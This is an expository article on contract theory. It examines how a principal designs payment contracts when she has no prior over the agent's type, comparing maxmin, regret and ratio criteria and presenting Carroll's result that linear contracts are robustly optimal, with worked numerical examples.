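# Contract design when the principal has no prior over the agent's type

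## What is a contract for, and what may the principal not know about the agent?

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party, the principal, can use payments to get another party, the agent, to act in her interest. The principal offers a contract, and the agent accepts it and acts. The two might be a landlord and a tenant farmer, an insurer and a policyholder, or a brand and the influencer who advertises it. The principal usually lacks some fact about the agent, such as how hard he finds the work. Most of the theory assumes she can assign probabilities to the possibilities before dealing with him, and economists call this distribution a prior. In contract design without a prior, she knows which types of agent she might face but not how likely each one is, and she must still choose a payment rule.

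Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, trace the need for incentives to the combination of conflicting aims and private information. If the agent's aims differed from the principal's but he had no private information, she could write a contract that dictated exactly what he did. He may know what he is doing while she sees only the result, which economists call hidden action or moral hazard. Or he may know what kind of agent he is when she does not, which they call hidden type or adverse selection.

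### Hidden action

In the hidden-action problem, the principal first commits to a contract, a rule fixing the payment for each outcome she can observe. The agent accepts or declines. If he accepts, he picks an action, which takes effort and which she cannot see. Chance then determines the output, with odds that depend on the action. The principal keeps the output and pays the agent according to the contract. Luck can make a lazy agent's output higher than a diligent one's, so the output is evidence of the action but not proof.

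Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, describes an action by the two features that matter for payoffs, a probability distribution F over output y and a cost c. An agent's technology is the set of actions available to him. Contract w pays the agent w(y) when output is y. If he takes the action (F, c), he expects E[w(y)] − c and the principal expects E[y − w(y)], where E denotes the average under F. Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about these averages. The payment cancels when the two payoffs are added, leaving a surplus of E[y] − c. The contract therefore divides the surplus and also affects its size by influencing which action the agent picks.

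An action is incentive compatible under a contract if no other action would give the agent a higher expected payoff. The participation condition, also called individual rationality, requires that the agent expect at least what he would get by walking away, which most models set at zero. Limited liability forbids payments below a fixed minimum, usually zero. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) notes that the participation condition is met automatically when payments cannot be negative and the agent has some action that costs him nothing.

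If two actions serve the agent equally well, the standard assumption is that he takes the one the principal prefers. This assumption matters little. Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020) observe in *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* that the principal can produce nearly the same behaviour by adding a vanishingly small share of her reward to the contract. Carroll reads the convention as shorthand for a contract that includes a recommended action along with the payments.

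### A running example, with everything known

In our running example, an agent can take an action with expected output 100 at a cost of 25, or do nothing, which costs him nothing and produces nothing. If the principal knows all this, she has no reason to offer an expected payment above 25, assuming he works when indifferent. A quarter share of output pays him 25 on average and leaves her with 75, the whole surplus. If the action yields 200 or nothing with equal probability, a bonus of 50 for an output of 200 works equally well, since it also costs her 25 on average.

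The principal can pay this little because an idle agent never produces anything, so any output proves he worked. The principal must pay more if an idle agent succeeds one time in ten. With a bonus b for success and nothing for failure, the agent gets 0.5b − 25 from working and 0.1b from idling, so he works only if b is at least 62.5. At that bonus, the principal pays 31.25 on average and keeps 68.75, and the agent earns 6.25 more than his effort costs him. Laffont and Martimort call this surplus a limited-liability rent. In general, if effort costs c and raises the chance of success from π₀ to π₁, the bonus must be c/(π₁ − π₀) and the rent is π₀c/(π₁ − π₀).

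The contract pays nothing for failure because an idle agent fails nine times in ten and a hard-working one only half the time, so a payment for failure would reward idleness. The likelihood ratio of an outcome is its probability under effort divided by its probability without effort, which here is 5 for success and 5/9 for failure. When the agent has two actions, the principal can induce the costlier one most cheaply by paying only for the outcome with the highest ratio.

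With two outcomes, one of them worthless, that contract is also a share of output, because 62.5 is 31.25 percent of 200. With three outcomes, the best contract can earn the principal more than any share of output. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, outcomes are worth 0, 1 or 7 to the principal. An idle agent always produces 0. An effort that costs the agent 1 yields 1 or 7 with equal probability, and an effort that costs 2 yields 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. The best contract pays 3 for the outcome worth 7 and nothing for the others, which leaves the principal 3.5 on average, while no share of output leaves her more than 3.

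Such contracts base pay on evidence of effort, so pay need not rise with the value of the output. Laffont and Martimort give an example with three levels of output, all equally likely if the agent works. If he does not, the middle level has probability 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each. The best contract rewards the highest and lowest outputs and pays nothing for the middle one, because the middle one is more likely if he does not work. In *Moral hazard and observability*, one of the field's founding papers, Holmstrom describes this logic as a kind of statistical inference from the outcome to the action. He adds that this description is not quite accurate, because a principal who knows the model already knows which action a rational agent will take under her contract. She bases pay on the outcome only because doing so changes what he does.

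### Selling the enterprise

The rent of 6.25 exists only because the principal cannot make the agent pay when he fails. If she could, she could give him the entire output in exchange for a fixed payment of 75, which is the contract w(y) = y − 75. An agent who works expects 100 − 75 − 25 = 0, and one who idles expects 20 − 75 = −55. He therefore works, and she collects 75 whatever the output. Hidden action does not reduce her profit under this contract, because the agent bears the full consequences of his choice.

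The sale also solves much of the problem of unknown types. Carroll notes that a principal who knows only some of the agent's actions could still charge him the best surplus those actions offer. The agent would use any other action only if it left him better off, and the principal would be paid the same either way. No contract could guarantee her more, because the agent may have no other actions. Limited liability matters so much to the rest of the subject because it makes the sale impossible. In the example, the agent would owe 75 every time he failed, and he does not have that money.

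He would need far less than that to remove the rent. A bonus of 56.25 for success and a fine of 6.25 for failure give him an expected payment of exactly 25 if he works and zero if he idles. An agent who can lose 6.25 therefore earns no rent, while one with no assets earns the full 6.25. The rent can also prevent worthwhile work. If success were worth 70 instead of 200, effort would be worth its cost of 25 because it would add 0.4 × 70 = 28 to expected output. But the principal would have to pay 31.25 for it, so she would rather pay nothing and accept the lower chance of success.

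Risk aversion, like limited liability, is an obstacle to a sale. Holmstrom assumes a risk-averse agent, who would demand compensation for carrying all the risk. Carroll assumes a risk-neutral agent, so limited liability is the only obstacle in his model.

### What the principal may not know

So far the principal has known everything except the agent's action. The agent's type is everything he knows about himself that she does not, and what it includes varies by model.

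The principal may not know the agent's costs. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) represents these unknown costs by one number θ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the cost of every action. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2024), in *Regret-Minimizing Contracts*, allow any set of possible cost lists, so one agent may find the first task easy and the second hard, while another finds the reverse. In the running example, the cost of 25 might be anything from 10 to 40.

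The principal may instead not know how productive the agent is. In Guruganesh and colleagues' 2020 model, all types have the same costs, but the same action produces good outcomes more often for one type than for another. They give the example of a health insurer whose customers can all exercise and go for check-ups, though some already have a medical condition.

Not knowing which actions the agent can take is a deeper form of ignorance. In Carroll's model, the principal knows some actions the agent can take and believes that any others may also be available to him. In the running example, the agent can certainly produce 100 at a cost of 25, and he may also be able to produce 30 at no cost.

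Finally, the principal may know the average output of every action but not how output varies around it. Dütting and colleagues describe such a model, which originates in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018). An expected output of 100 could mean 100 every time, or 1,000 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, and a bonus for hitting a target would pay out very differently in the two cases. Some models combine several kinds of ignorance. *Matching Tasks to Agents* (2026) mentions work in which private information affects both costs and outcome distributions.

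When only the agent's costs or available actions are in doubt, the principal can still assign probabilities to the outputs of a given action. Carroll's principal has no prior over which technology the agent has, but she and the agent agree on the probability of each output once he has chosen an action. Carroll defends this assumption by suggesting that the risk in a given action comes from fairly familiar physical events, whereas whole technologies are too abstract to reason about in probabilities.

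### Menus and the information rent

A principal who faces several possible types of agent can offer a menu of contracts and let the agent's choice reveal his type. She has to pay for this information, however. The mechanism is easiest to see when she can observe the agent's action but not his cost, as in Laffont and Martimort's model of a buyer and a seller.

Suppose that q units are worth 10q − q²/2 to the buyer, and that the seller's cost per unit is either 2 or 4. A buyer who could see the cost would order 8 units from the low-cost seller for 16, and 6 units from the high-cost seller for 24. Both sellers would break even. If she cannot see the cost and offers both deals, the low-cost seller will take the high-cost seller's deal, because he would be paid 24 for 6 units that cost him 12. To get 8 units from him, she must raise the price for those 8 units to 28, which gives him the same profit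 of 12. This profit is called his information rent, and it equals the difference in cost per unit times the quantity in the high-cost seller's deal, here 2 × 6.

A menu is incentive compatible if every type likes the contract meant for him at least as well as any other on offer. The buyer loses nothing by restricting herself to menus with one contract per type, because under any procedure each type would end up with some deal, and she can list those deals instead. Economists call this the revelation principle. The rent also depends on when the seller learns his cost. Here he knows it before he sees the menu. If a risk-neutral seller without limited liability had to sign before learning it, the buyer could recover the rent in advance.

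Hidden action and hidden type often occur together, and then the principal has to use the menu to influence both which contract the agent chooses and which action he then takes. Martimort, Poudou and Thomas (2025), in *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability*, find that the best contract in their setting always mixes features of the two separate problems. Not every menu separates types. Guruganesh, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *The Power of Menus in Contract Design*, point out that if every contract on the menu is a plain share of output, every agent picks the largest share, so offering that share alone would have the same result.

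In the standard Bayesian approach, the principal knows the probability of each type and picks the incentive-compatible menu with the highest expected profit. Let the seller have the low cost with probability ν. At ν = 1/2 the menu above earns the buyer 19 on average, but she can do better by ordering less from the high-cost seller. Each unit she cuts from that order loses some surplus if his cost is high and saves her 2 in rent if it is low. Her best order from the high-cost seller is 6 − 2ν/(1 − ν) units, which is 4 when ν = 1/2. She then offers 4 units for 16 or 8 units for 24, and earns 20 on average, compared with 25 if she could see the cost. The formula reaches zero at ν = 3/4, and from that point on she does best to turn the high-cost seller away. Every number in the menu for ν = 1/2 except the 8 units depends on ν.

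## Why is a contract hard to choose when types have no probabilities?

A buyer who cannot assign a value to ν cannot calculate that menu. If she instead guesses the agent's type and writes the best contract for that guess, the contract does badly when the guess is even slightly wrong.

### Contracts fitted to one type

Slightly underestimating the agent's cost can cost the principal far more than slightly overestimating it. In the running example, the best contract for a known cost of 25 leaves the agent indifferent between working and idling. If his cost is really 26, he stays idle and the principal's profit falls from 75 to 0. If it is 24, he works and she earns 75, only 1 less than she could have earned.

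Nearly every contract fitted to a known type is sensitive to small errors about that type. To induce an action as cheaply as possible, the principal lowers the payments until the agent is indifferent between that action and another. In the example with outcomes worth 0, 1 or 7, the best contract gives the agent a net payoff of 0.5 from either the effort that costs 2 or the effort that costs 1. If the costlier effort actually costs 2.01, he switches to the cheaper one and the principal's profit drops from 3.5 to 2.5. Dütting and colleagues count this sensitivity among the drawbacks of optimal contracts.

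Shares of output have the same problem. In that example, if the agent's share is just below a quarter, he makes no effort and the principal earns nothing. At a quarter, he makes the cheaper effort and she earns 3. As she raises the share further, her profit falls towards 2 because she pays more for the same effort. At a half, he switches to the costlier effort and her profit jumps back to 3. Her profit is highest at these two shares, which are also the only ones at which a slightly less willing agent would make less effort.

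The principal can protect herself by paying more than her guess requires, but she has to decide how much more. Suppose the agent's cost in the running example is anywhere from 10 to 40. A payment of 40 makes every type work and earns her 60, while a payment of 10 earns her 90 from an agent whose cost is 10 and nothing from any other type. Her best payment for each type equals that type's cost, so no single payment is best for all of them. She needs a rule for weighing gains with one type against losses with another.

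### Choosing with a prior

A principal with a prior can weight her payoff from each type by that type's probability. Suppose a task is worth 1 to her, and the agent's cost c of doing it lies between 0 and 1. She can see whether he has done it, so the contract is a payment p on completion, and he does the task if c is at most p. Her expected profit is (1 − p)F(p), where F(p) is the probability that his cost is at most p, so the best payment depends on her prior.

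When F is smooth, so is her expected profit, and a small mistake in p reduces it only slightly. But the best payment varies greatly with F. If all costs are equally likely, she should pay 1/2, which earns 1/4 on average. If F(c) = cᵏ for some positive k, she should pay k/(k + 1). Every payment strictly between 0 and 1 is therefore best for some prior.

If a principal who knows nothing about the cost treats all its possible values as equally likely, her best payment depends on how she describes the cost. Suppose the task is to clear a square field, and the cost equals the field's area. If she treats all side lengths from 0 to 1 as equally likely, F(c) is the square root of c and the best payment is 1/3, instead of the 1/2 that is best when all areas are equally likely. She knows as little about the side as about the area, so she has no grounds for preferring either payment.

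When the agent has several actions to choose from, the best menu of contracts for a given prior can be very long. *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2022) studies agents who differ only in their cost per unit of effort. Even then, the best menu may need a number of contracts proportional to the number of types. The principal's profit from the best menu can also fall when the prior shifts towards lower costs.

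Alon and colleagues find that the principal can often earn nearly as much as she would from the best contract by paying the agent a fixed share of output, provided the prior leaves enough uncertainty about the agent. Even a wide prior can leave too little uncertainty. If costs are spread evenly from 1 to 100 but only agents with costs very close to 1 are worth employing, the principal in effect knows the type of anyone she would employ, and paying a share of output may earn her far less than the best contract.

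Finding the best contract for a prior is also hard. For one known type, the principal can find the cheapest way to induce each action and compare the results. This takes one linear program (an optimisation problem that can be solved quickly) per action. With several types, this method needs a separate program for every way of assigning actions to types. Five actions and 20 types give about 95 trillion programs. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that even getting within some fixed percentage of the best profit is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists expect no algorithm to do it quickly in every case.

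Choosing a contract is hard even when types differ in only one number, a restriction that makes auctions easier to design. *A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design* (Castiglioni, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to convert any problem with K types, however much they differ, into one with K + 1 types that differ only in their cost per unit of effort. A good solution to the second problem yields a good solution to the first, so the second must be just as hard. It is NP-hard to secure a fraction of the best profit much larger than 1/K with a single contract, or any constant fraction with a menu. Both results hold even for regular priors, the well-behaved distributions for which auctions are simple to design.

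Some cases are easier. *Bayesian Agency* (2021) gives fast algorithms for the best single contract when there are few types or few outcomes. *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently* (2022) shows that a principal can quickly compute an almost optimal menu if its entries are lotteries over contracts. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (2022) lists such menus as tractable, but not single contracts or menus without lotteries.

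Castiglioni and colleagues construct cases in which the best menu earns more than the best single contract by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of actions. They also cite evidence from the construction industry that firms hardly ever use menus and nearly always write a variant of a fixed-price or cost-plus contract. Limited liability is part of the reason menus can earn more. If the principal could require payments from the agent, and no combination of other actions reproduced any action's output distribution, a single contract would earn as much as any menu and would be quick to compute.

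### Three criteria for choosing without a prior

Without a prior, the principal can still compare contracts by how badly each one might turn out. Let Θ be the uncertainty set, U(w, θ) her expected profit from contract w against type θ, and V(θ) the most she could earn if she knew the type. The three main criteria measure "badly" in different ways:

- Maxmin: choose w to maximise the minimum of U(w, θ) over all θ in Θ.
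- Regret: choose w to minimise the maximum of V(θ) − U(w, θ) over all θ in Θ.
- Ratio: choose w to maximise the minimum of U(w, θ)/V(θ) over all θ in Θ, counting the ratio as 1 where V(θ) is zero.

If the cost in the running example is between 10 and 40 and the principal can only offer a fixed payment, paying 40 is best under all three criteria. It guarantees her 60. Her regret is largest when the cost is 10, because she earns 60 when she could have earned 90. The regret is then 30 and the ratio is 2/3. Agents with the highest costs would reject any lower payment, leaving her with nothing. The criteria disagree once she can randomise, or once the uncertainty set includes agents who are hardly worth hiring.

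If the principal had a prior, minimising expected regret would be the same as maximising expected profit, because the average of V(θ) does not depend on what she does (*Robust Monopoly Regulation*, 2019). Regret is useful to a principal who suspects that a prior exists but does not know it. Bernasconi and colleagues show that, whatever the prior, a contract's expected profit falls short of the best expected profit by at most the contract's largest regret. This holds because an average loss cannot exceed the largest one, and a principal who knows only the prior cannot earn more than one who knows the type.

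The maxmin criterion comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1950 recommended it for problems where the prior does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, provided a foundation in preferences for a more general version. They start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people are indifferent between betting on red and betting on black in either urn, but would rather bet on the first urn than the second. No probabilities fit these choices, since red and black in the second urn would each need a probability below one half.

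Gilboa and Schmeidler describe such a person as holding a set of priors and judging each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. They prove that people behave this way exactly when their preferences satisfy five axioms. The two most important are uncertainty aversion and certainty independence. Under uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either one, because mixing can serve as a hedge. Under certainty independence, mixing two options with the same sure thing doesn't change their ranking. The rule reduces to ordinary expected utility when the set holds a single prior, and to Wald's criterion, which judges each option by its worst-case payoff, when the set holds every possible prior.

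Leonard Savage proposed the regret criterion in 1951. The ratio criterion is best known from computer science, where researchers use it to judge online algorithms, which have to act before they have seen all their input. *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2000) shows that any pattern of choices that fits one of the maxmin, regret and ratio criteria also fits the other two, if one is free to choose the payoffs. This is because a table of regrets, with the signs reversed, can serve as a table of payoffs for the maxmin criterion. All three criteria judge a choice by its worst case, which they measure by payoff, regret or ratio respectively.

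### The main objections

A small payoff table from *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) shows the main objection to each criterion. Here the rows are two contracts, and the columns give the principal's profit with each of two types of agent.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract A | 0 | 20 |
| Contract B | 1 | 10 |

Under the maxmin criterion she picks B, which guarantees 1 instead of 0. She gives up 10 against type 2 to gain 1 against type 1. She would still pick B if A earned her 2,000 against type 2, because the criterion compares only the contracts' lowest payoffs, however small the difference between them.

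Maxmin choices can also reverse when a coin toss decides whether the principal's chosen contract takes effect. Suppose that if it does not, she gets 20 from type 1 and 0 from type 2. Contract A now gives her 10 on average against either type, while B gives 10.5 against type 1 and 5 against type 2. She switches to A, even though the coin and the fallback are the same for both contracts, because the fallback hedges against A's low payoff from type 1. Whether this makes the switch reasonable is disputed. Gilboa and Schmeidler think axioms should leave room for hedging.

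Under the regret criterion she picks A from the start, because her regret from A is at most 1, while her regret from B is 10 if the agent is of type 2. The coin toss halves these numbers, so it does not change her choice. Adding a third contract can change it. If contract C earns 15 against type 1 and nothing against type 2, the largest regret becomes 15 for A, 14 for B and 20 for C. Adding C therefore makes her switch from A to B, although she does not choose C itself. In contract design, her choice depends in the same way on which contracts count towards V(θ). A law that forbids some kind of bonus can change which share of output she should offer, even if she would never have paid the bonus.

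Puppe and Schlag make this trade-off precise. They start with axioms that all the criteria share, including one that says splitting a state into two identical copies should change nothing. A rule that gives every state the same probability would violate that axiom. Among the criteria that satisfy the shared axioms, maxmin is the only one that satisfies certainty independence and whose rankings never depend on what else is available. Regret is the only one whose rankings stay the same when options are mixed with any fallback, as in the coin toss, and when other options are added, unless an added option is the single best choice in some state. Both results require the possible payoffs in different states to overlap. If every payoff against bad types is lower than every payoff against good types, the axioms behind maxmin also allow the principal to ignore the bad types.

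Theorists now define the subject partly by how choices depend on the available options. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats this dependence as the observable sign that a decision maker perceives ambiguity. His survey *New Perspectives on Statistical Decisions Under Ambiguity* (2012) connects the axioms to the use of worst-case rules in statistics.

The ratio criterion has a different weakness, since its ranking depends on where zero is set. In the table, it favours B, which guarantees half of the best profit against either type, while A earns none of it against type 1. If the principal also receives 10 from another source whatever happens, A guarantees 10/11 of the best profit and B only 2/3. The criterion then favours A, although the extra income should not affect the choice. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, replies that zero often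 has a natural meaning, such as no sale or no trade. For a principal, it could be the profit she makes without the agent.

Hartline prefers ratios because they do not depend on scale. Multiplying all payoffs by 1,000 multiplies the guarantee and the regret by 1,000 but leaves the ratio unchanged, so the same ratio can measure a rule's performance in small and large markets. He compares a robust rule to an estate agent or an online marketplace, which also charge a percentage.

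### A task worth 1 at an unknown cost

The criteria give very different advice about the task that is worth 1 to the principal and costs the agent anywhere from 0 to 1. Under maxmin, every payment from 0 to 1 is equally good, so offering nothing is as good as offering 1/2, because every offer guarantees the principal zero. If she offers less than 1, the agent's cost may be higher than the payment, and he would then refuse. If she offers 1, he always accepts, but she keeps nothing.

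Judging a contract by the fraction of the available profit it secures does not help her here. If she offers a fixed payment below 1, an agent whose cost is slightly above that payment refuses, and she gets none of the profit he could have brought her. A lottery over payments also fails, because agents with costs very close to 1 accept only payments that are even closer. As costs approach 1, any lottery gives these payments less and less probability, so the fraction she secures shrinks to zero.

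Payments do differ in their worst-case regret. A principal who knew the agent's cost c would pay exactly c and earn 1 − c. If she pays p and the agent accepts, her regret is p − c, which is largest when his cost is zero, where it equals p. If he refuses, his cost is above p and her regret is 1 − c, which can be almost 1 − p. Raising p therefore increases the most she can overpay and reduces the most she can lose from a refusal. Her worst-case regret is the larger of p and 1 − p, which is smallest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2.

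She can reduce her regret by drawing the payment at random and showing it to the agent before he decides. Suppose she offers 1/3 or 5/9 with equal probability. An agent with no costs accepts both, so she earns 5/9 on average instead of 1. If his cost is just above 1/3, he accepts only the higher payment, and she earns 2/9 on average instead of almost 2/3. If his cost is just above 5/9, he refuses both, and she earns nothing instead of almost 4/9. Her regret is therefore at most 4/9. This bound uses her average earnings over the draw, so it requires that the agent's cost not depend on which payment she draws.

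More payments do better still. Suppose she uses n equally likely payments that leave her with x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, from the smallest amount to the largest, and that she wants the same regret r at every point where an agent drops out. Agents who refuse every payment could have earned her almost x₁, so x₁ = r. Agents who accept only the highest payment could have earned her almost x₂, and they bring her x₁/n on average, so x₂ = r + x₁/n = r(1 + 1/n). Each further step multiplies the amount by 1 + 1/n again. After n steps it must reach 1, which is what an agent with no costs could have earned her. Hence

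r = 1/(1 + 1/n)ⁿ.

This is 1/2 for one payment, 4/9 for two and about 0.386 for ten. As the number of payments n grows, it approaches 1/e (about 0.368) but never reaches it. Bernasconi and colleagues use this task to show that a lottery over a list of separate payments may never attain the lowest possible regret.

A continuous lottery does attain it. In 2008, Bergemann and Schlag solved the problem for a seller who does not know how much a buyer would pay. *Robust Price Discrimination* (2024) states that problem with buyers' values from 0 to 1, which makes it the same as the principal's. An agent with cost c corresponds to a buyer who would pay 1 − c, and a payment of p corresponds to a price of 1 − p. Hartline gives a proof that carries over to the contract as follows.

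The principal draws her payment from 0 to 1 − 1/e, about 0.632, with density 1/(1 − p). Higher payments are more likely, and the average payment is 1/e. An agent with cost c accepts any payment of at least c. Each accepted payment leaves her with 1 − p, which cancels the density, so her expected profit is simply the length of the interval from c to 1 − 1/e:

∫ (1 − p) · 1/(1 − p) dp = 1 − 1/e − c.

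The principal could have earned 1 − c, so her regret is 1/e for every cost c up to 1 − 1/e. If the cost is higher, the agent refuses every payment and her regret is 1 − c, which is less than 1/e.

No lottery over payments can guarantee the principal a regret below 1/e. Suppose the agent's cost is random and is at most c with probability 1/(e(1 − c)), for c from 0 to 1 − 1/e. The cost is then zero with probability 1/e and never exceeds 1 − 1/e. A payment p in that range earns the principal (1 − p) · 1/(e(1 − p)) = 1/e on average, and higher payments earn less, so no lottery earns her more than 1/e on average. If she knew the cost each time, she would earn 2/e on average. Her average regret is therefore at least 1/e, and her largest regret is at least as large as the average.

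The opponent's distribution works because it makes all payments from 0 to 0.632 equally profitable. It is a kind of prior, constructed to be as unhelpful as possible, and the principal need not believe in it. If all costs were equally likely, the lottery would earn her 0.20 on average, compared with 0.25 from a fixed payment of 1/2. With the lottery, she would also never hire an agent whose cost is above 0.632, although he could still be worth up to 0.368 to her.

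### How the uncertainty set changes the answer

Maxmin did not single out a contract in the example because the uncertainty set included an agent with a cost of 1, from whom no contract could earn anything. If the principal can rule out costs above 0.9, all three criteria lead to definite but very different choices. Under maxmin she pays 0.9, because the agent might refuse anything less. Under the regret criterion she uses the same lottery as before. Under the ratio criterion she pays 0.9 with probability 0.303 and spreads the remaining probability over payments p between 0 and 0.9 with density 0.303/(1 − p). Hartline's formulas give the following results.

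| Criterion | Lowest expected profit | Smallest fraction of V(θ) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Ratio | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Regret | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |

With the maxmin payment, the principal earns only 0.1, even from an agent who would work for nothing. With the regret lottery, she earns nothing from agents with costs above 0.632, because she loses little by not hiring them. With the ratio lottery, she earns about 30 percent of the possible profit from every agent.

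Maxmin is also the most sensitive to the exact value of the highest possible cost. If that cost rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the maxmin payment rises to 0.99 and the guarantee falls to a tenth of what it was. The best ratio falls from 0.30 to 0.18, and the regret lottery does not change. A principal who is unsure whether to include a few very costly agents therefore has more reason to worry under maxmin.

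The criteria move closer together as the set of possible types narrows. *Robust Auction Design with Support Information* (Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes, 2023) gives the general formulas for a seller who knows that the buyer's value lies between a and b. The smallest regret is b/e if a is at most b/e, and a · ln(b/a) otherwise. The best ratio is 1/(1 + ln(b/a)). For the principal, b is 1 and a is 1 minus the highest possible cost. If the cost is at most 0.2, she can limit regret to 0.18 and secure 82 percent of the full-information profit by randomising. A fixed payment of 0.2 has a regret of 0.2 and secures 80 percent, so randomising adds very little.

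Knowing only the range of types makes the maxmin problem trivial in many settings. Carrasco, Luz and colleagues (2015) explain in *Robust Mechanisms* that when leaving the agent an information rent is costly, a principal who knows nothing about the distribution offers the contract she would choose if she knew the agent was the least favourable type. The payment of 0.9 is an example, since she would pay the same to an agent whose cost she knew to be 0.9.

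Carrasco and colleagues therefore let the principal know the average type as well. The uncertainty set is then a set of distributions, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, and her guarantee is her lowest expected profit over them. They find that her profit must rise linearly with the agent's quality once he is good enough to deal with. Otherwise, an opponent could shift probability towards less profitable types without changing the average. They study cases in which profit is not proportional to the quantity traded, but the reasoning also applies to the task worth 1.

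Suppose the principal knows only that the average cost is 1/2, so costs may again be as high as 1. For a fixed payment p above 1/2, the worst distribution consists of agents with zero cost and agents with costs just above p, in proportions that make the average 1/2. The share who accept is then about 1 − 1/(2p), so her best fixed payment is about 0.71, which guarantees her 0.086. She can guarantee 0.187 with a lottery over payments between 0 and 0.813, again with a density proportional to 1/(1 − p). Under maxmin, she was indifferent among all payments before she knew the average cost, but now she prefers a specific lottery.

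The best choice also depends on what the principal knows. Bergemann and Schlag, in *Robust Monopoly Pricing*, consider a seller who has a model of demand and believes that the true demand is close to it. Under maxmin she sets one fixed price, while under the regret criterion she always randomises. The 2011 version adds that under either criterion she charges less than she would if she trusted the model completely. Similarly, a principal who doubts her prior pays the agent more.

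A higher variance in buyers' values can raise or lower the seller's best price, depending on what else the seller knows and what the seller is aiming for. *Robust Competitive Ratio for Deterministic Monopoly Pricing* (2025) compares its results with earlier work on sellers who know the mean and variance of buyers' values. In the earlier work, values had no upper limit and the maxmin price fell as the variance rose. When the seller also knows a maximum value and aims for the best competitive ratio, the best fixed price rises with the variance once the variance is large.

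## What is the best contract if the agent may have actions unknown to the principal?

In the last section's main example, the principal knew which actions the agent could take and was unsure only of their costs to him. She may also not know everything he can do. If he can earn a payment through actions she doesn't know about, he may take them even if they bring her very little.

In Carroll's model, the agent's true technology A can be any set that contains the known actions, A₀. The principal follows the maxmin criterion, so she wants the contract with the highest guarantee. Carroll proves that no contract has a higher guarantee than the best linear one. He assumes that both parties are risk-neutral, that neither payments nor costs can be negative, and that at least one known action has an expected output above its cost.

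### How a bonus can fail

Suppose the known action in the running example yields 0, 100 or 200 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its output still averages 100, and it still costs the agent 25. The principal offers a bonus of 50 if output is at least 100. If the agent takes the known action, he earns the bonus with probability 3/4, so his expected payoff is 37.5 − 25 = 12.5 and the principal's is 100 − 37.5 = 62.5.

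But the agent may also have an action that costs him nothing and yields 100 with a probability slightly above 1/4, and nothing otherwise. It earns him slightly more than 12.5, so he prefers it. The principal then keeps 50 about a quarter of the time, or about 12.5 on average.

A smaller bonus can reduce the principal's guaranteed payoff. A bonus of 33.33 would just cover the agent's cost and would earn her 75 if he had no other actions. But the known action would then give him no net gain, so he would switch to any free action with a chance of reaching the target, however small. Her guarantee is therefore zero. The best bonus for reaching 100 is about 58, which guarantees her only 13.4.

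### What a share of output guarantees

Now suppose the principal offers the agent half the output. The known action pays him 50 on average and costs him 25, which leaves him 25. He will take another action only if it leaves him at least 25 after costs, so his average payment is at least 25 whatever he does. The principal's half equals his, so she earns at least 25 too.

With a share of α, the principal keeps (1 − α)/α for every unit she pays the agent. He could earn αE[y] − c from any known action (F, c), so his expected payment is at least the largest of these amounts. Multiplying it by (1 − α)/α gives her guarantee, which is the maximum over the known actions of

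(1 − α)E[y] − ((1 − α)/α)c.

The principal cannot guarantee herself more than this, because the agent may have a free action that pays him only slightly more than the best known action does. In the running example, the average output of such an action can be as low as 100 − 25/α.

| Agent's share | Lowest average output | Principal's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 37.5 | 22.5 |
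| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 60% | 58.3 | 23.3 |
| 80% | 68.8 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 75 | 0 |

Giving the agent a larger share of output leaves the principal with less of each unit, but it also raises the lowest average output the agent might choose to produce.

*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) interprets the theorem as meaning that any unknown action that benefits the agent also benefits the principal. This is too strong. If an agent with a half share earns 25 after costs while the principal earns 50, he will switch to an action that produces 52 at no cost, because he then earns 26. The principal's profit falls to 26. A linear contract ties her profit to the agent's payment, but he cares about his payment minus his costs. She will earn something whatever he does, but a new action can still reduce her profit.

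### The best share

For a single known action, the guarantee equals E[y] + c − αE[y] − c/α. Its derivative with respect to α is −E[y] + c/α², which is zero when

α = √(c/E[y]).

At this share the guarantee is E[y] + c − 2√(cE[y]), which equals (√E[y] − √c)². In the running example the best share is √(25/100) = 1/2, and the guarantee is (10 − 5)² = 25. Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort* gives the example of an action that produces 90 at a cost of 10, for which a share of one third guarantees 40. By the formula, one third is the best share.

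The best share depends only on the ratio of cost to output. If the known action cost 4 instead of 25, the principal would offer 20 percent and guarantee herself 64 out of a surplus of 96. If it cost 64, she would offer 80 percent and guarantee herself only 4 out of 36.

If the principal knows several actions, she bases the share on the one with the largest √E[y] − √c, which may not be the one with the largest surplus. Suppose the agent can also produce 60 at a cost of 5. The surplus from this action is 55, compared with 75 from the original one, but it lets her guarantee herself 30.4 by offering the agent a share of 29 percent.

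If instead his second known action produces 30 at no cost to him, she does best to offer nothing, and he still produces the 30. This relies on the convention that an indifferent agent chooses the action the principal prefers.

### Why no other contract guarantees more

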